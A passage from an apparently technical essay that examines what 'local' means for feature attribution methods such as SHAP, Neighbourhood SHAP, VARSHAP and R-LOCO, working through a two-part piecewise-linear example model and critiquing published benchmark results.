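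The zeros look more misleading when another feature has a nonzero score. Suppose the model also adds 5 if a third independent binary feature is 1. At (1, 1, 1) the prediction is 5, the average prediction is 2.5, and the scores are 0, 0 and 2.5. A reader would probably conclude that only the third feature matters, but changing the first feature from 1 to 0 would raise the output from 5 to 7.

A score is zero only if the contributions balance exactly, but they can partly cancel whenever they have different signs. In the two-part model, learning $X_6$ raises the expected output by 0.15 if we know $X_1$ and $X_2$ but not $X_3$. It lowers the expected output by 0.45 if we know $X_3$ but not the other two. The score of −0.15 is an average over these and other contexts.

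Dropping the less informative subsets would remove the cancellation but violate efficiency, which requires the scores to add up to the gap between the prediction and the average. If we counted only what each binary feature adds when the other is known, both would score −1 at (1, 1). Those scores add up to −2, while the gap is 0.

### Local as the active part of the model

Whether the credit for $X_3$ is a mistake depends on what "local" means. Amoukou and Brunel treat the locally important features as those with nonzero coefficients in the linear function that applies at the instance. By this standard their objection succeeds, because $X_3$ has a coefficient of zero there and still ranks first.

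The standard is hard to apply more widely. A smooth model has no separate parts. In an ordinary decision tree, each leaf outputs a constant, so all the coefficients in the active part are zero. No feature then counts as locally important, not even those tested on the way to the leaf. One could count the switching features as well, but Amoukou and Brunel leave them out of their evaluation because they may also be globally important.

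This kind of locality is also hard to combine with scores that account for the whole output. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that for piecewise-linear models in general, no method with one score per feature can produce scores that depend only on the linear function in force at the instance and also allow the model's output to be recovered from the scores and the instance. A linear function of $D$ features has $D$ coefficients and an intercept, which is one number too many for $D$ scores.

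They illustrate the conflict with integrated gradients, a method that adds up a model's rate of change along a straight line from a baseline to the instance. Their model outputs $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With (0, 0) as the baseline, $x_1$ and $x_2$ score 10 and 6 at (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). The same linear function applies at both points, but the ranking reverses because most of the line to (1.5, 1.5) lies in the region where the other function applies.

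A defender of Shapley explanations could use this result to argue that the first standard is too strict. Suppose the second part of the two-part model returned $X_3 + X_4 + 10$. The average prediction would rise from 0 to 5, and the gap would change from 0.3 to −4.7. Any scores that add up to the gap would have to change, even though the active part would stay the same.

But this defence doesn't justify the credit for $X_3$. The additional −5 goes entirely to $X_6$, and $X_3$ still scores 0.225. In the original model, scores of 0.2 for $X_1$, 0.1 for $X_2$ and zero for everything else would also add up to 0.3. We get these scores if we always reveal $X_6$ first. So efficiency alone doesn't force us to credit $X_3$. The credit comes from including the orders in which we reveal $X_6$ later.

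### Local as sensitivity near the instance

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) calls a method "local" only if it describes how the output responds to tiny changes around the instance. It calls a method "global" if it measures a feature's effect relative to a baseline, even when the method explains a single prediction. Shapley explanations are global in this sense. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls both kinds local and treats the size of the change as a separate matter.

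Ancona and colleagues describe a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar in the second investment raises the prediction far more than one in the first. But if someone put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first would account for 105,000 dollars of the predicted capital and the second for only 10,000.

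At our instance of the two-part model, the sensitivities are 1 for $X_1$ and $X_2$ and 0 for the other features. The Shapley scores don't reflect these sensitivities. If we changed the coefficient of $X_3$ from 1 to 100, the score of $X_3$ would rise to 22.5, and with a coefficient of −1 it would be −0.225. In both cases, the model would respond to small changes around the instance exactly as before.

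*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) extends this point to all methods, including SHAP, whose scores are linear in the model and add up to the gap between the model's output and its baseline output. For moderately rich classes of models, such as neural networks, these methods can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves.

Averaging over subsets is only one reason a feature can get credit that doesn't reflect how the model behaves near an instance. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the model $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, whose only feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone with $x = 1$ gets an output of 2. The average output is 0, so the feature's score is 2. This person might conclude that a higher value of $x$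 would be even better, but the output is already at its maximum, so any change in $x$ would lower it. With a single feature, the empty subset is the only one to average over, so averaging can't be the cause.

*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of locality to the reference distribution instead. Methods like SHAP usually replace hidden values with values from the whole dataset, so the scores can reflect average effects more than the model's behaviour around the instance. In the two-part model, the unwanted credit arises only when both causes are present. $X_3$ receives credit only from subsets in which $X_6$ is hidden, and only because some of the replacement values for $X_6$ are positive. If they were all close to −0.5, $X_3$ would score zero even when averaging over all subsets.

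Sensitivity also has problems as an explanation. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports that two gradient methods gave features with linear effects a relevance of about 1 throughout. It concludes that such methods are unsuitable for measuring a feature's effect on an individual prediction. In the two-part model, the gradient gives $X_1$ and $X_2$ equal scores, although $x_1$ contributes twice as much to the output as $x_2$. It also gives zero to $X_6$, which determined which formula applied.

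Neither approach reflects how close an instance is to a boundary. If $x_6$ were −0.001, a tiny increase would raise the prediction from 0.3 to 0.9, but the gradient and the Shapley scores would be the same as at −0.5. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* finds the same insensitivity in a model where the sign of one feature selects between $2x_2^2$ and $-x_2^2$. With $x_2$ fixed at 2, the switching feature's SHAP score has the same absolute value at every distance from the boundary, though one might expect a larger score near it.

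### Local as the difference from the average case

A defender of the Shapley value can accept these results and reply that its scores serve a different purpose, which is to explain why this case received this prediction instead of the average one. Kumar and colleagues phrase this question as "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?"

The inactive part of the model matters for the third question because it helps determine the average. If we knew only that $x_3 = 0.9$, we should expect an output of 0.45, since the model uses $X_3$ for half of the population. Learning $x_6$ would make us give up that expectation. The positive score of $X_3$ and the negative score of $X_6$ describe these two steps, averaged over all orders. In this sense the scores answer the third question correctly, and they are the only answer that satisfies the axioms.

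The reply also explains cancellation. In the example with the third binary feature, the first two features together don't change the expected output, so they don't help explain why the prediction is 2.5 above average. Zero credit is a reasonable answer to that question, but the wrong one for someone who wants to know whether changing either feature would matter.

The reply works less well for the individual score of $X_3$. Neither the prediction nor the average depends on the value of $x_3$, but two of the scores do:

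| $x_3$ | Prediction | Average prediction | Score of $X_3$ | Score of $X_6$ | Sum of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.225 | 0.3 | 0.075 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.225 | −0.15 | 0.075 |

The instance's value of $X_3$ affects the calculation only when we combine it with a positive value of $X_6$ from some other case. Such combinations are realistic here because the features are independent, but they are not the case we want to explain. The sum of the two scores is a sensible answer to why this prediction differs from the average, but how it divides between $X_3$ and $X_6$ depends on the decision to treat all orders of adding features alike. A reader who has every score and knows how the two features interact can still interpret them correctly, but one who sees only a ranking will take $X_3$ for the main reason.

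Kumar and colleagues doubt that a prediction should be compared with the average, because there may be no case whose prediction equals the average, and it may not be what anyone expected. They also doubt that averaging over all possible contrasts is a sensible summary, because people usually explain something by selecting the contrasts that matter. In one of their examples, a beetle grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. If it has both, neither was necessary, so the temperature is the better explanation, and they object to dividing the credit among all three.

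The division is not necessarily bad, though. If each of the three conditions holds independently in half of all cases, the temperature scores 0.46 and each mutation 0.08, so the ranking agrees with the explanation that people prefer.

*The Explanation Game* (2019) keeps the contrast with reference cases but lets the person who wants the explanation choose them. An employee who asks about a loan decision may want to be compared with other employees instead of all applicants. If every reference case has $X_6 \le 0$, the scores in the two-part model are 0.2 for $X_1$, 0.1 for $X_2$ and zero for every other feature, although the average still includes every subset.

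## Comparing with similar cases instead of the whole population

In the two-part model, $X_3$ gets undeserved credit only when the average includes subsets that omit $X_6$ and the reference cases (the cases that supply values for the hidden features) include some from the other side of the switch. Removing either condition brings the score of $X_3$ to zero.

We can keep every subset but draw hidden values only from cases with $X_6 \le 0$. Or we can keep all the reference cases and score each feature by its last contribution, which is what it adds when all the other features are already known. For the instance used before, with a prediction of 0.3, the scores are:

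| Reference cases | Contributions counted | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_6$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Average over all subsets | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.225 | −0.15 | 0.3 |
| Only $X_6 \le 0$ | Average over all subsets | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| All | Last contribution only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |

$X_4$ and $X_5$ score zero throughout. Both repairs give $X_1$ and $X_2$ exactly the amounts that the model adds up, but they score $X_6$ differently. If every reference case has $X_6 \le 0$, learning $x_6$ can't change the expected output, so $X_6$ scores zero. If we hide $X_6$ alone and use all the reference cases, the output is 0.3 half the time and 0.9 the other half, so learning $x_6$ lowers the expected output from 0.6 to 0.3.

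The last contributions also violate efficiency, because they add up to 0 instead of the gap of 0.3. And they don't completely remove the inactive part of the model, because the value of $x_3$ still affects the score of the switch $X_6$, though no longer its own. If $x_3$ were −0.9 instead of 0.9, the last contribution of $X_6$ would be +0.6.

In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of reference distribution and the choice of contributions as separate dimensions of an explanation. They prove that if two explanations hide features in the same way, only interactions between features can make them differ. This is why the second row of the table needs no further correction. Among cases with $X_6 \le 0$, the model is $X_1 + X_2$, which has no interactions, so $X_1$ adds 0.2 to every subset.

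### Which comparison answers the question

In the lending example, an employee who wants to be compared only with other employees should get an attribution of zero for $X_6$, because all employees have the same value of $X_6$.

But the employee may suspect that being an employee was the problem. The restricted explanation can't confirm this, since it gives employment status zero no matter how much the two formulas differ. If $X_6$ recorded something that a lender must not use, comparing people only within their own group would hide that use from a regulator. The last contribution of −0.3 does show that employment status matters, although it understates the effect of switching. The other formula would give this person 0.9, which is 0.6 more. The contribution is only half that size because half of the reference cases are employees too.

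Letzgus, Müller and Montavon (2024) make a similar point in *XpertAI* about models that predict quantities. "Why is the output above 0?" and "Why is the output above 50?" are different questions, and an explanation has to address the one the user asked. Here, "why 0.3 and not 0?" leads to $X_1$ and $X_2$, while "why 0.3 and not 0.9?" leads to $X_6$ alone.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that changing the reference cases changes the quantity that SHAP estimates, so more computing power doesn't remove the resulting differences between explanations.

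### Neighbourhood SHAP

In the two-part model we know where the switch is. For most models we don't, and an obvious substitute is to prefer reference cases that are close to the instance. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* proposed this in 2021 under the name Neighbourhood SHAP. It keeps the average over all subsets and changes only the value function:

$$v(S) = \frac{\sum_i w_i(S)\, f\bigl(x_S,\, x^{(i)}_{\bar S}\bigr)}{\sum_i w_i(S)}, \qquad w_i(S) = \exp\left(-\frac{D\bigl(x_{\bar S},\, x^{(i)}_{\bar S}\bigr)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

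Here $\bar S$ is the set of hidden features, $x^{(i)}$ is a reference case and $D$ is a distance, such as Euclidean distance. To compute $v(S)$, one fills in the hidden features from each reference case, runs the model, and takes a weighted average of the outputs. A reference case gets less weight the further its values for these features are from the instance's own. Only the hidden features count towards the distance, so the same reference case can have a large weight for one subset and almost none for another.

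The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how quickly the weights fall. With a very large bandwidth, all weights are equal and the result is ordinary SHAP. As the bandwidth shrinks to zero, the replacements become indistinguishable from the original values and all scores go to zero. At intermediate bandwidths, the four axioms still hold, but the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the *local* average, so scores at different bandwidths are on different scales.

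The threshold model mentioned earlier, which outputs $2x_2^2$ if $x_1 > 0$ and $-x_2^2$ otherwise, shows the effect of comparing with similar cases. Let both features be independent and standard normal, with $x_2 = 2$. Ordinary SHAP gives $x_1$ a score of 3.75 whenever $x_1$ is positive. With a bandwidth of 0.5, Neighbourhood SHAP gives it a score of about 4.3 at $x_1 = 0.1$ but only about 0.04 at $x_1 = 1$, where almost no nearby cases lie across the threshold. Fitting a straight line near the instance does worse. When $x_1$ is slightly below zero, the line gives $x_2$ a clearly positive score, although $x_2$ only lowers the output on that side.

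Neighbourhood SHAP does not, however, reproduce the clean scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the two-part model. With a bandwidth of 0.5 the exact scores are:

| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_6$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood SHAP | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.009 | −0.042 | −0.019 |

The credit for $X_3$ has fallen from 0.225 to 0.009, but the scores of the features that the model uses have fallen almost as much, so $X_3$ still ranks above $X_2$. Those scores fell because nearby cases also have similar values of $X_1$. The weighted average of $X_1$ among them is 0.19, so knowing that $x_1$ is 0.2 changes very little. A smaller neighbourhood doesn't help, because at a bandwidth of 0.25 the scores of $X_1$ and $X_3$ are both negligible and $X_3$ is ahead again.

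Cases on the same side of the switch are a different reference group from cases nearby. The group with $X_6 \le 0$ includes people with very different values of $X_1$, so $X_1$ can still get its full 0.2. Neighbourhood SHAP explains why this output differs from those of close neighbours, and where the model is linear there is often little difference to explain.

People also can't tell from a local comparison which way to change a feature. In the example where the output is at its maximum of 2 when $x = 1$, a bandwidth of 0.5 reduces the feature's score from 2 to 0.12, but the score is still positive even though raising $x$ would lower the output.

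### What the neighbourhood costs

*On Locality of Local Explanation Models* reports two cases on real data in which comparing with similar cases reverses the sign of a feature's score. In a prediction of daily bike rentals on a very warm day, temperature gets a positive SHAP score, because rentals generally rise with temperature (a correlation of +0.47), but a negative score when the bandwidth is small. The correlation among days with nearly the same temperature is also negative, but at −0.08 it is weak evidence that heat puts cyclists off. In a housing model, the share of "lower status" residents gets a negative SHAP score but a positive local one. Its correlation with price is −0.76 overall and +0.15 among similar neighbourhoods.

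Nearby replacements also produce fewer impossible combinations of values. This makes it harder to build a model that discriminates on real people's data but not on the artificial inputs that SHAP creates. In a test with a recidivism dataset, Neighbourhood SHAP's explanations of such a model were less misleading than those of ordinary SHAP.

The main drawback is that a small neighbourhood may contain very few cases, which makes the scores noisy. This gets worse quickly as the number of features grows. Suppose we have 1,000 reference cases with independent standard normal features, a bandwidth of 1, and an instance at the centre of the data. With ten features hidden, the weighted average is about as precise as a plain average over 53 cases, and with twenty hidden it is about as precise as one over 3. Unusual instances, which are often the ones people want explained, have even fewer neighbours.

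The user also has to choose a distance and a bandwidth. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* suggests plotting the scores over a range of bandwidths, which requires no new runs of the model because only the weights change. It also suggests widening the bandwidth where data are sparse, so that the closest quarter of the cases never holds more than three quarters of the weight. A wider bandwidth stabilises the scores but makes the comparison less local for instances with few neighbours. The experiments used Euclidean distance, which can be misleading when there are many features, and the local method's advantage in predicting nearby outputs was smaller for datasets with more features.

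### Measuring variance near the instance

VARSHAP, a more recent method by Gajewski and colleagues, deals with the shrinking scores by using a value function that measures the variance of the output instead of its average. It computes this variance by adding random noise to the hidden features, centred on the instance's own values. A feature is important if fixing it reduces this local variance. VARSHAP still averages over all subsets with the usual weights.

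In the two-part model, noise too small to make $X_6$ positive gives $X_3$ and $X_6$ scores of zero, as desired. It also gives $X_1$ and $X_2$ equal scores, because both have a coefficient of 1 and receive the same amount of noise. For a linear model, the score is minus the squared coefficient times the variance of the noise, so it does not depend on whether the feature raised or lowered this prediction. VARSHAP is thus closer to measuring how sensitive the output is to each feature than to dividing the output among the features.

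Gajewski and colleagues tested the locality of their method, VARSHAP, with three groups of simulated patients. In one dataset, the outcome for everyone was $X_1 + 0.2X_2$. In another, a distant group followed a different formula, but nothing changed around the patient at (0, 0). SHAP's score for $X_2$ for this patient went from positive to negative. The scores from VARSHAP and from LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model to the outputs near an instance, stayed about the same. Whether SHAP made a mistake again depends on the question being asked, because changing the distant group also changed the average that SHAP compares the patient with.

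In their benchmark on three real datasets, VARSHAP had an average rank of 3.39 among eight method variants, ahead of KernelSHAP, a standard way of estimating SHAP scores from a sample of subsets, at 3.74. VARSHAP's lead came from measures of stability and brevity. On the six measures of faithfulness, which check whether high-scoring features affect the output, KernelSHAP ranked best on three and LIME on the other three.

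In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, a study of text classifiers, Lu (2025) argues that a replacement should carry no information about the output, which is the opposite of drawing replacements from a neighbourhood of the original. If a plausible substitute for a word is as influential as the word itself, the word's contribution can look too small or even have the wrong sign. The tiny scores of $X_1$ and $X_2$ above illustrate this problem.

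### Dividing the input space into regions

Another approach is to find the switches themselves. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) fit a decision tree that splits the input space into regions where the model is approximately additive, meaning that features hardly interact, and then explain the model separately in each region. In the two-part model, the ideal tree has a single split at $X_6 = 0$, and the explanation in each region is the second row of the first table.

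Laberge and colleagues recommend reporting the tree along with the scores. A reader who looks at both can then see that $X_6$ determines which formula applies, even though its score is zero.

Herbinger and colleagues extended the idea in 2026 to other kinds of explanation, including global ones and scores for groups of features. Their algorithm tries possible splits and keeps those that most reduce the difference between first contributions (what a feature adds to the empty subset) and last contributions. The Shapley value averages these contributions and those in between, so it generally gets closer to both as the difference shrinks. In one of their examples, the sign of a third feature determines which of two formulas applies, much as $X_6$ does. With 2,000 samples, the algorithm correctly splits that feature at zero.

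In the hourly bike rental data, the first splits separated working days from other days, because rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon otherwise. For a gradient-boosted tree model, one level of splits reduced the disagreement between first and last contributions to 30% of its original size, two levels to 12% and three to 4%. Results for a neural network and a random forest were almost the same.

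These figures show that the choice of contributions matters less within the regions, but not that the regions are the right comparison for a given person. Methods can agree even when the comparison is the wrong one. The approach works best when effects change abruptly. If they change smoothly, it can take many regions to remove the interactions, and a long list of regions isn't a simple explanation. Memory use also grows with the square of the number of cases, and Herbinger and colleagues used 1,000 cases.

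Another option is to merge features instead of splitting the cases. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* (Laberge and Ahmad) proves that explanation methods agree once no interactions remain between the groups of features. Merging suits the two-part model poorly, though. $X_6$ interacts with each of $X_1$ to $X_4$, so all five would end up in one group with a single score of 0.3.

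*Feature Importance via Sets of Locally Performant Linear Models* also starts by finding a neighbourhood where the model or the data behave stably, but then measures importance across many near-optimal models instead of one.

### How R-LOCO works

Amoukou and Brunel combine both repairs in their own method, R-LOCO (Regional Leave Out COvariates). It uses last contributions and then averages them over similar cases:

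1. Train a model on all features, and one more model for each feature that leaves that feature out.
2. For every case, record how much the prediction error rises when each feature is left out. With six features, this gives a list of six numbers per case.
3. Cluster the cases by these lists, so that cases which depend on the same features end up together.
4. Average each number within a cluster. These averages are the explanation for every case in the cluster.

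A new case joins the cluster whose members have the smallest total distance from it, measured in the original features. As written, this rule favours small clusters, since a sum over fewer members tends to be smaller. Using the average distance instead would avoid the problem.

For our instance, with exact models and squared error, the error rises by 0.04 without $X_1$, by 0.01 without $X_2$, by 0.09 without $X_6$ and not at all without $X_3$, $X_4$ or $X_5$. These are the squares of the last contributions in the first table. If the cluster contains all cases with $X_6 \le 0$, averaging turns the three positive numbers into 1/3 each. $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_6$ are therefore equally important in the final explanation, for this instance and every other one in the region.

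Clustering cases by their errors makes more sense than clustering them by their raw inputs, where $X_1$ to $X_5$ vary as much as $X_6$ and obscure the switch. The lists of errors differ between the two parts of the model. Cases in one part have positive entries for $X_1$ and $X_2$ and zeros for $X_3$ and $X_4$, and cases in the other have the reverse.

Amoukou and Brunel prove that if a cluster lies entirely within one region of a piecewise-linear model, R-LOCO's scores for features that do not define the boundaries between regions depend only on the linear function in that region. This is false for features that do define the boundaries. For example, if the coefficient of $X_3$ were 100 instead of 1, $X_3$ would still score zero among cases with $X_6 \le 0$, but the score of $X_6$ would rise from 1/3 to about 834.

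If the cluster contains cases from other regions, the features that matter in those regions also receive some of the score, in proportion to those regions' share of the cases. If a tenth of the cases came from the other side of the switch, $X_3$ would score about 0.03 and $X_1$ about 0.3. This is a much milder problem than the ranking errors of the Shapley explanation.

The clustering also can't find some regions. Amoukou and Brunel give the example of a model that outputs $X_2$ if $X_1 \ge 0$ and $-X_2$ otherwise. With both features symmetric around zero, leaving out either one raises the squared error by $x_2^2$ on both sides of the switch, so the lists are identical. They propose adding the signed changes in the output to the lists, which they say separates the two sides.

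The extended lists don't separate the two sides of the model when $X_2$ can be positive or negative. The cases (1, −0.5) and (−1, 0.5) both have an output of −0.5, and all their entries match, including the signed ones. The lists instead separate positive outputs from negative ones. This failure has little effect on the scores in this model, because both sides use the same features to the same extent. But R-LOCO can't show that $X_2$ raises the output on one side and lowers it on the other.

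### Do the synthetic tests support R-LOCO?

Amoukou and Brunel compared the methods on three models whose active features are known. The first is the two-part model. The second has ten features and returns $X_1 + X_2^2 + \sqrt{|X_3|}$ on one side of a switch and the same function of $X_4$, $X_5$ and $X_6$ on the other. The third has two switches, each selecting between two products of features.

For each case they left out the switching features, ranked the rest by absolute score, and counted how many of the top places went to features that the active part uses. There are as many top places as used features (two, three and four in the three models). The table gives the share of correct places, averaged over 50 runs, along with what a random ranking of the non-switching features would achieve:

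| Method | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| R-LOCO, clustering the raw inputs | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Leave-one-out averaged over all cases (global LOCO) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Shapley explanation | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Random ranking (calculated) | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

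R-LOCO is clearly ahead on the first two models. On the third, clustering by errors has almost no advantage over clustering the raw inputs. Other clustering settings gave results between 0.57 and 0.68, far below the 0.94 that R-LOCO reaches when given the regions.

The figures for the Shapley explanation are hard to believe. In the first model, unused features should take only about 20% of the top two places, so with exact scores the share going to used features should be 0.80, not 0.41. $X_5$ can't explain the gap because its exact score is zero. Accidentally leaving $X_6$ in the ranking wouldn't fully explain it either. Even if $X_6$ took one of the two places in every case, a used feature would take the other in 17 cases out of 18, giving 0.47.

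In the second model, the used features again have three times the weight of their unused counterparts, and the two groups have the same distributions. Exact scores must therefore be correct for more than half of the places, but the reported figure is 0.30.

The paper's appendices do not explain this. According to them, the scores came from the exact explainer in the SHAP software library, with held-out data supplying the hidden values. Using a limited number of reference cases adds some sampling error, but the error would have to be very large to reduce 0.80 to 0.41. All three Shapley figures are close to those of a random ranking, which suggests a mistake in the comparison more than a property of Shapley values. The text also gives a range of 30% to 66% for the correct shares of SHAP and LIME, but none in the table is above 53%.

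The theoretical criticism doesn't depend on these figures, since the credit for $X_3$ follows from the formula. But the practical difference is probably much smaller than it looks in the table. On the first model, the fair comparison is 0.97 against about 0.80.

Amoukou and Brunel also did not test an important baseline. Steps 1 and 2 of R-LOCO already produce a leave-one-out score for each case, and these scores could be used without the clustering. In their derivation for the first model, $X_3$ and $X_4$ score exactly zero in every case with $X_6 \le 0$, while $X_1$ and $X_2$ score above zero unless they equal their averages. With exact models, single-case scores would therefore put the correct features in every top place. The same holds for the other two models, including the third, where R-LOCO reaches only 0.67.

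So using last contributions removes the false credit, and clustering can only bring some of it back by mixing regions. Clusters may still be useful when the models are imperfect or the outcomes noisy, because the change in error for one case is then unreliable and an average is steadier. They also prevent a feature from scoring zero merely because its value is average. The experiments don't establish how much clustering improves on single-case scores.

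Last contributions can also miss relevant features. In the OR model at (1, 1), leaving out either value doesn't change the output, so R-LOCO would assign both features zero importance if the cluster contained only such cases.

### The masking tests

Real data come with no list of correct features, so Amoukou and Brunel used a masking test on two public datasets, Diabetes and California (house prices). They trained XGBoost models, set the features that each method ranked highest to zero, and measured how the prediction error changed. Masking the top features of a good ranking should raise the error a lot, while masking the bottom features should raise it only a little. Their comparison included SHAP, LIME, the regional trees of Laberge and colleagues, and a version of SHAP that averages the scores within clusters.

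On Diabetes, R-LOCO did better than all the other methods throughout. On California, it was best for the three highest-ranked features, and the regional trees were slightly better after those. R-LOCO was also best at identifying features that one can mask with little loss. Clustering the SHAP scores did not improve on ordinary SHAP, so averaging within groups is not enough by itself.

These results are more informative than the synthetic ones because the features are correlated, as they usually are in practice. Still, the test suits R-LOCO because both the test and R-LOCO's scores measure prediction error, whereas SHAP scores describe the model's output whether or not it is accurate. A Shapley method that divides up the error, such as SAGE applied within each region, would have been a closer comparison.

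Setting a feature to zero is also not the same as removing it. The California data include latitude and longitude, and zero is far from California's range for both unless the features are standardised first, which the description of the test doesn't mention. Without standardisation, a large rise in error might show only that the model predicts badly for a location far outside the data. The comparison also omits single-case leave-one-out scores, although clustering would have had the best chance of showing a benefit here, with trained models and noisy outcomes.

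## What the best submodel for a single prediction could mean

For a whole dataset, the best submodel is the one with the lowest prediction error among all submodels of a given size. Finding it, which statisticians call best subset selection, is computationally hard even for linear regression. However, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes solvers that find provably best subsets of hundreds to a few thousand features.

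One can also fix the acceptable error and minimise the size, or add a penalty for each feature to the error and minimise the sum. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that methods for explaining single predictions use the same three forms. For a single prediction, however, "error" has a different meaning.

The best submodel for a single prediction should match the model's own prediction, $f(x)$, rather than the true outcome. If the model is wrong about this case, a submodel that gets the outcome right does little to explain the model's error. But a single case provides only one number to match, and a poor submodel can match it by chance.

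### Four definitions and a test case

Let $F_S$ be the model's output when the features in $S$ have the instance's values and the hidden features are random. Its average is the value function $v(S)$ used so far. There are at least four ways to say that $S$ does well at this instance:

1. The average output is close to the prediction: $|E[F_S] - f(x)|$ is small.
2. The output is usually close to the prediction: the expected squared deviation $E[(F_S - f(x))^2]$ is small.
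3. The decision based on the output stays the same with at least a chosen probability $\delta$.
4. The prediction can't change at all, whatever values the hidden features take.

We can test the definitions on the two-part model ($X_1 + X_2$ if $X_6 \le 0$, and $X_3 + X_4$ otherwise). We keep the earlier instance ($x_1 = 0.2$, $x_2 = 0.1$, $x_4 = 0$, $x_6 = -0.5$) but lower $x_3$ from 0.9 to 0.6. The prediction is still 0.3. For the third definition, suppose a lender approves everyone with a positive output, so this person gets the loan.

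| Known features | Average output | Expected squared deviation from 0.3 | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.757 | 0.5 |
| $X_1$ | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| $X_3$ | 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| $X_1, X_2$ | 0.15 | 0.378 | 0.75 |
| $X_1, X_6$ | 0.2 | 0.343 | 0.6 |
| $X_3, X_6$ | 0 | 0.757 | 0.5 |
| $X_1, X_2, X_3$ | 0.45 | 0.212 | 0.9 |
| $X_1, X_2, X_6$ | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| $X_1, X_2, X_3, X_4$ | 0.45 | 0.045 | 1 |

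### A match on average can be a coincidence

By the first definition, the best small subset is $X_3$ alone. Each part of the model applies half the time, and the two parts have average outputs of 0 and 0.6 when $x_3$ is 0.6, so the average output is exactly 0.3. But the model doesn't use $X_3$ for this person. The match is a coincidence, and it disappears if $x_3$ is 0.5 or 0.7. It also disappears if we learn $X_6$, which brings the average output back to 0.

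The empty set can pass this test too. If $x_2$ were −0.2 instead of 0.1, the prediction would be 0, which is also the average prediction over the whole population. The empty set's submodel, which uses no information about the person, would then match the prediction exactly. That might satisfy someone who only asks why the prediction differs from the average, but it doesn't explain how the model arrived at 0.

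For classifiers that are very sure of themselves, the average output is more informative. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, look for the subset of at most $k$ features with the highest average output, given that the model classified the instance as positive. They justify this with a lower bound on the probability that the decision stays the same:

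$$P(\text{same decision}) \ge \frac{E[F_S] - T}{U_S - T}$$

Here $T$ is the threshold for a positive decision and $U_S$ is the highest output still possible once the features in $S$ are known. Suppose a classifier outputs probabilities, the threshold is 0.5, and the average output given $S$ is 0.98. Since no output can exceed 1, the decision stays the same with probability at least 0.48/0.5 = 0.96. With an average output of 0.55, the same formula gives a lower bound of only 0.1.

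Maximising the average output can select a subset with a lower bound. Wang and colleagues allow outputs on the log-odds scale, which has no upper limit, so we can treat the two-part model's outputs as log-odds and set $T$ to 0. Among subsets of three features, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ have the highest average output, 0.45, but outputs of up to 1.6 remain possible, so the bound is only 0.28. For $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_6$, the average is only 0.3, but no higher output is possible, so the bound is 1. A higher average output guarantees a higher bound only if $U_S$ stays the same.

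### Squared deviation

The second definition accounts for the coincidence. If we know only $X_3$, the first part of the model contributes an expected squared deviation of 2/3 + 0.09 and the second contributes 1/3 + 0.09. Their average is 0.59, not much better than the 0.757 for knowing nothing. Knowing only $X_1$ gives 0.55, which is slightly better.

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, use this criterion (they halve it, which doesn't affect the ranking). They borrow the idea from data compression, where one looks for the shortest description that still allows a good reconstruction. The expected squared deviation splits into two parts:

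$$E[(F_S - f(x))^2] = (E[F_S] - f(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}(F_S)$$

The first definition uses only the first term. For $X_3$, that term is 0 and the variance is 0.59, so the outputs are far from 0.3 even though their average is 0.3. With $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_6$ known, both terms are zero.

Learning the value of a feature that the model uses can make a subset score worse on this criterion. For example, adding $X_6$ to $X_3$ raises the expected squared deviation from 0.59 to 0.757. Before we learn $X_6$, the known value of $X_3$ keeps the output near 0.3 in the cases where the second part applies. Once we learn $X_6$, we know that the second part doesn't apply, so knowing $X_3$ no longer helps. This effect matters a great deal for the search for good subsets.

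### The same decision

The third definition is the natural one when people care more about the decision than the exact output. The quantity is usually called the same decision probability. It treats an output just above the threshold the same as one far above it. Wang and colleagues object to this because a doctor, for example, cares about the odds that a patient has cancer as well as the yes-or-no answer.

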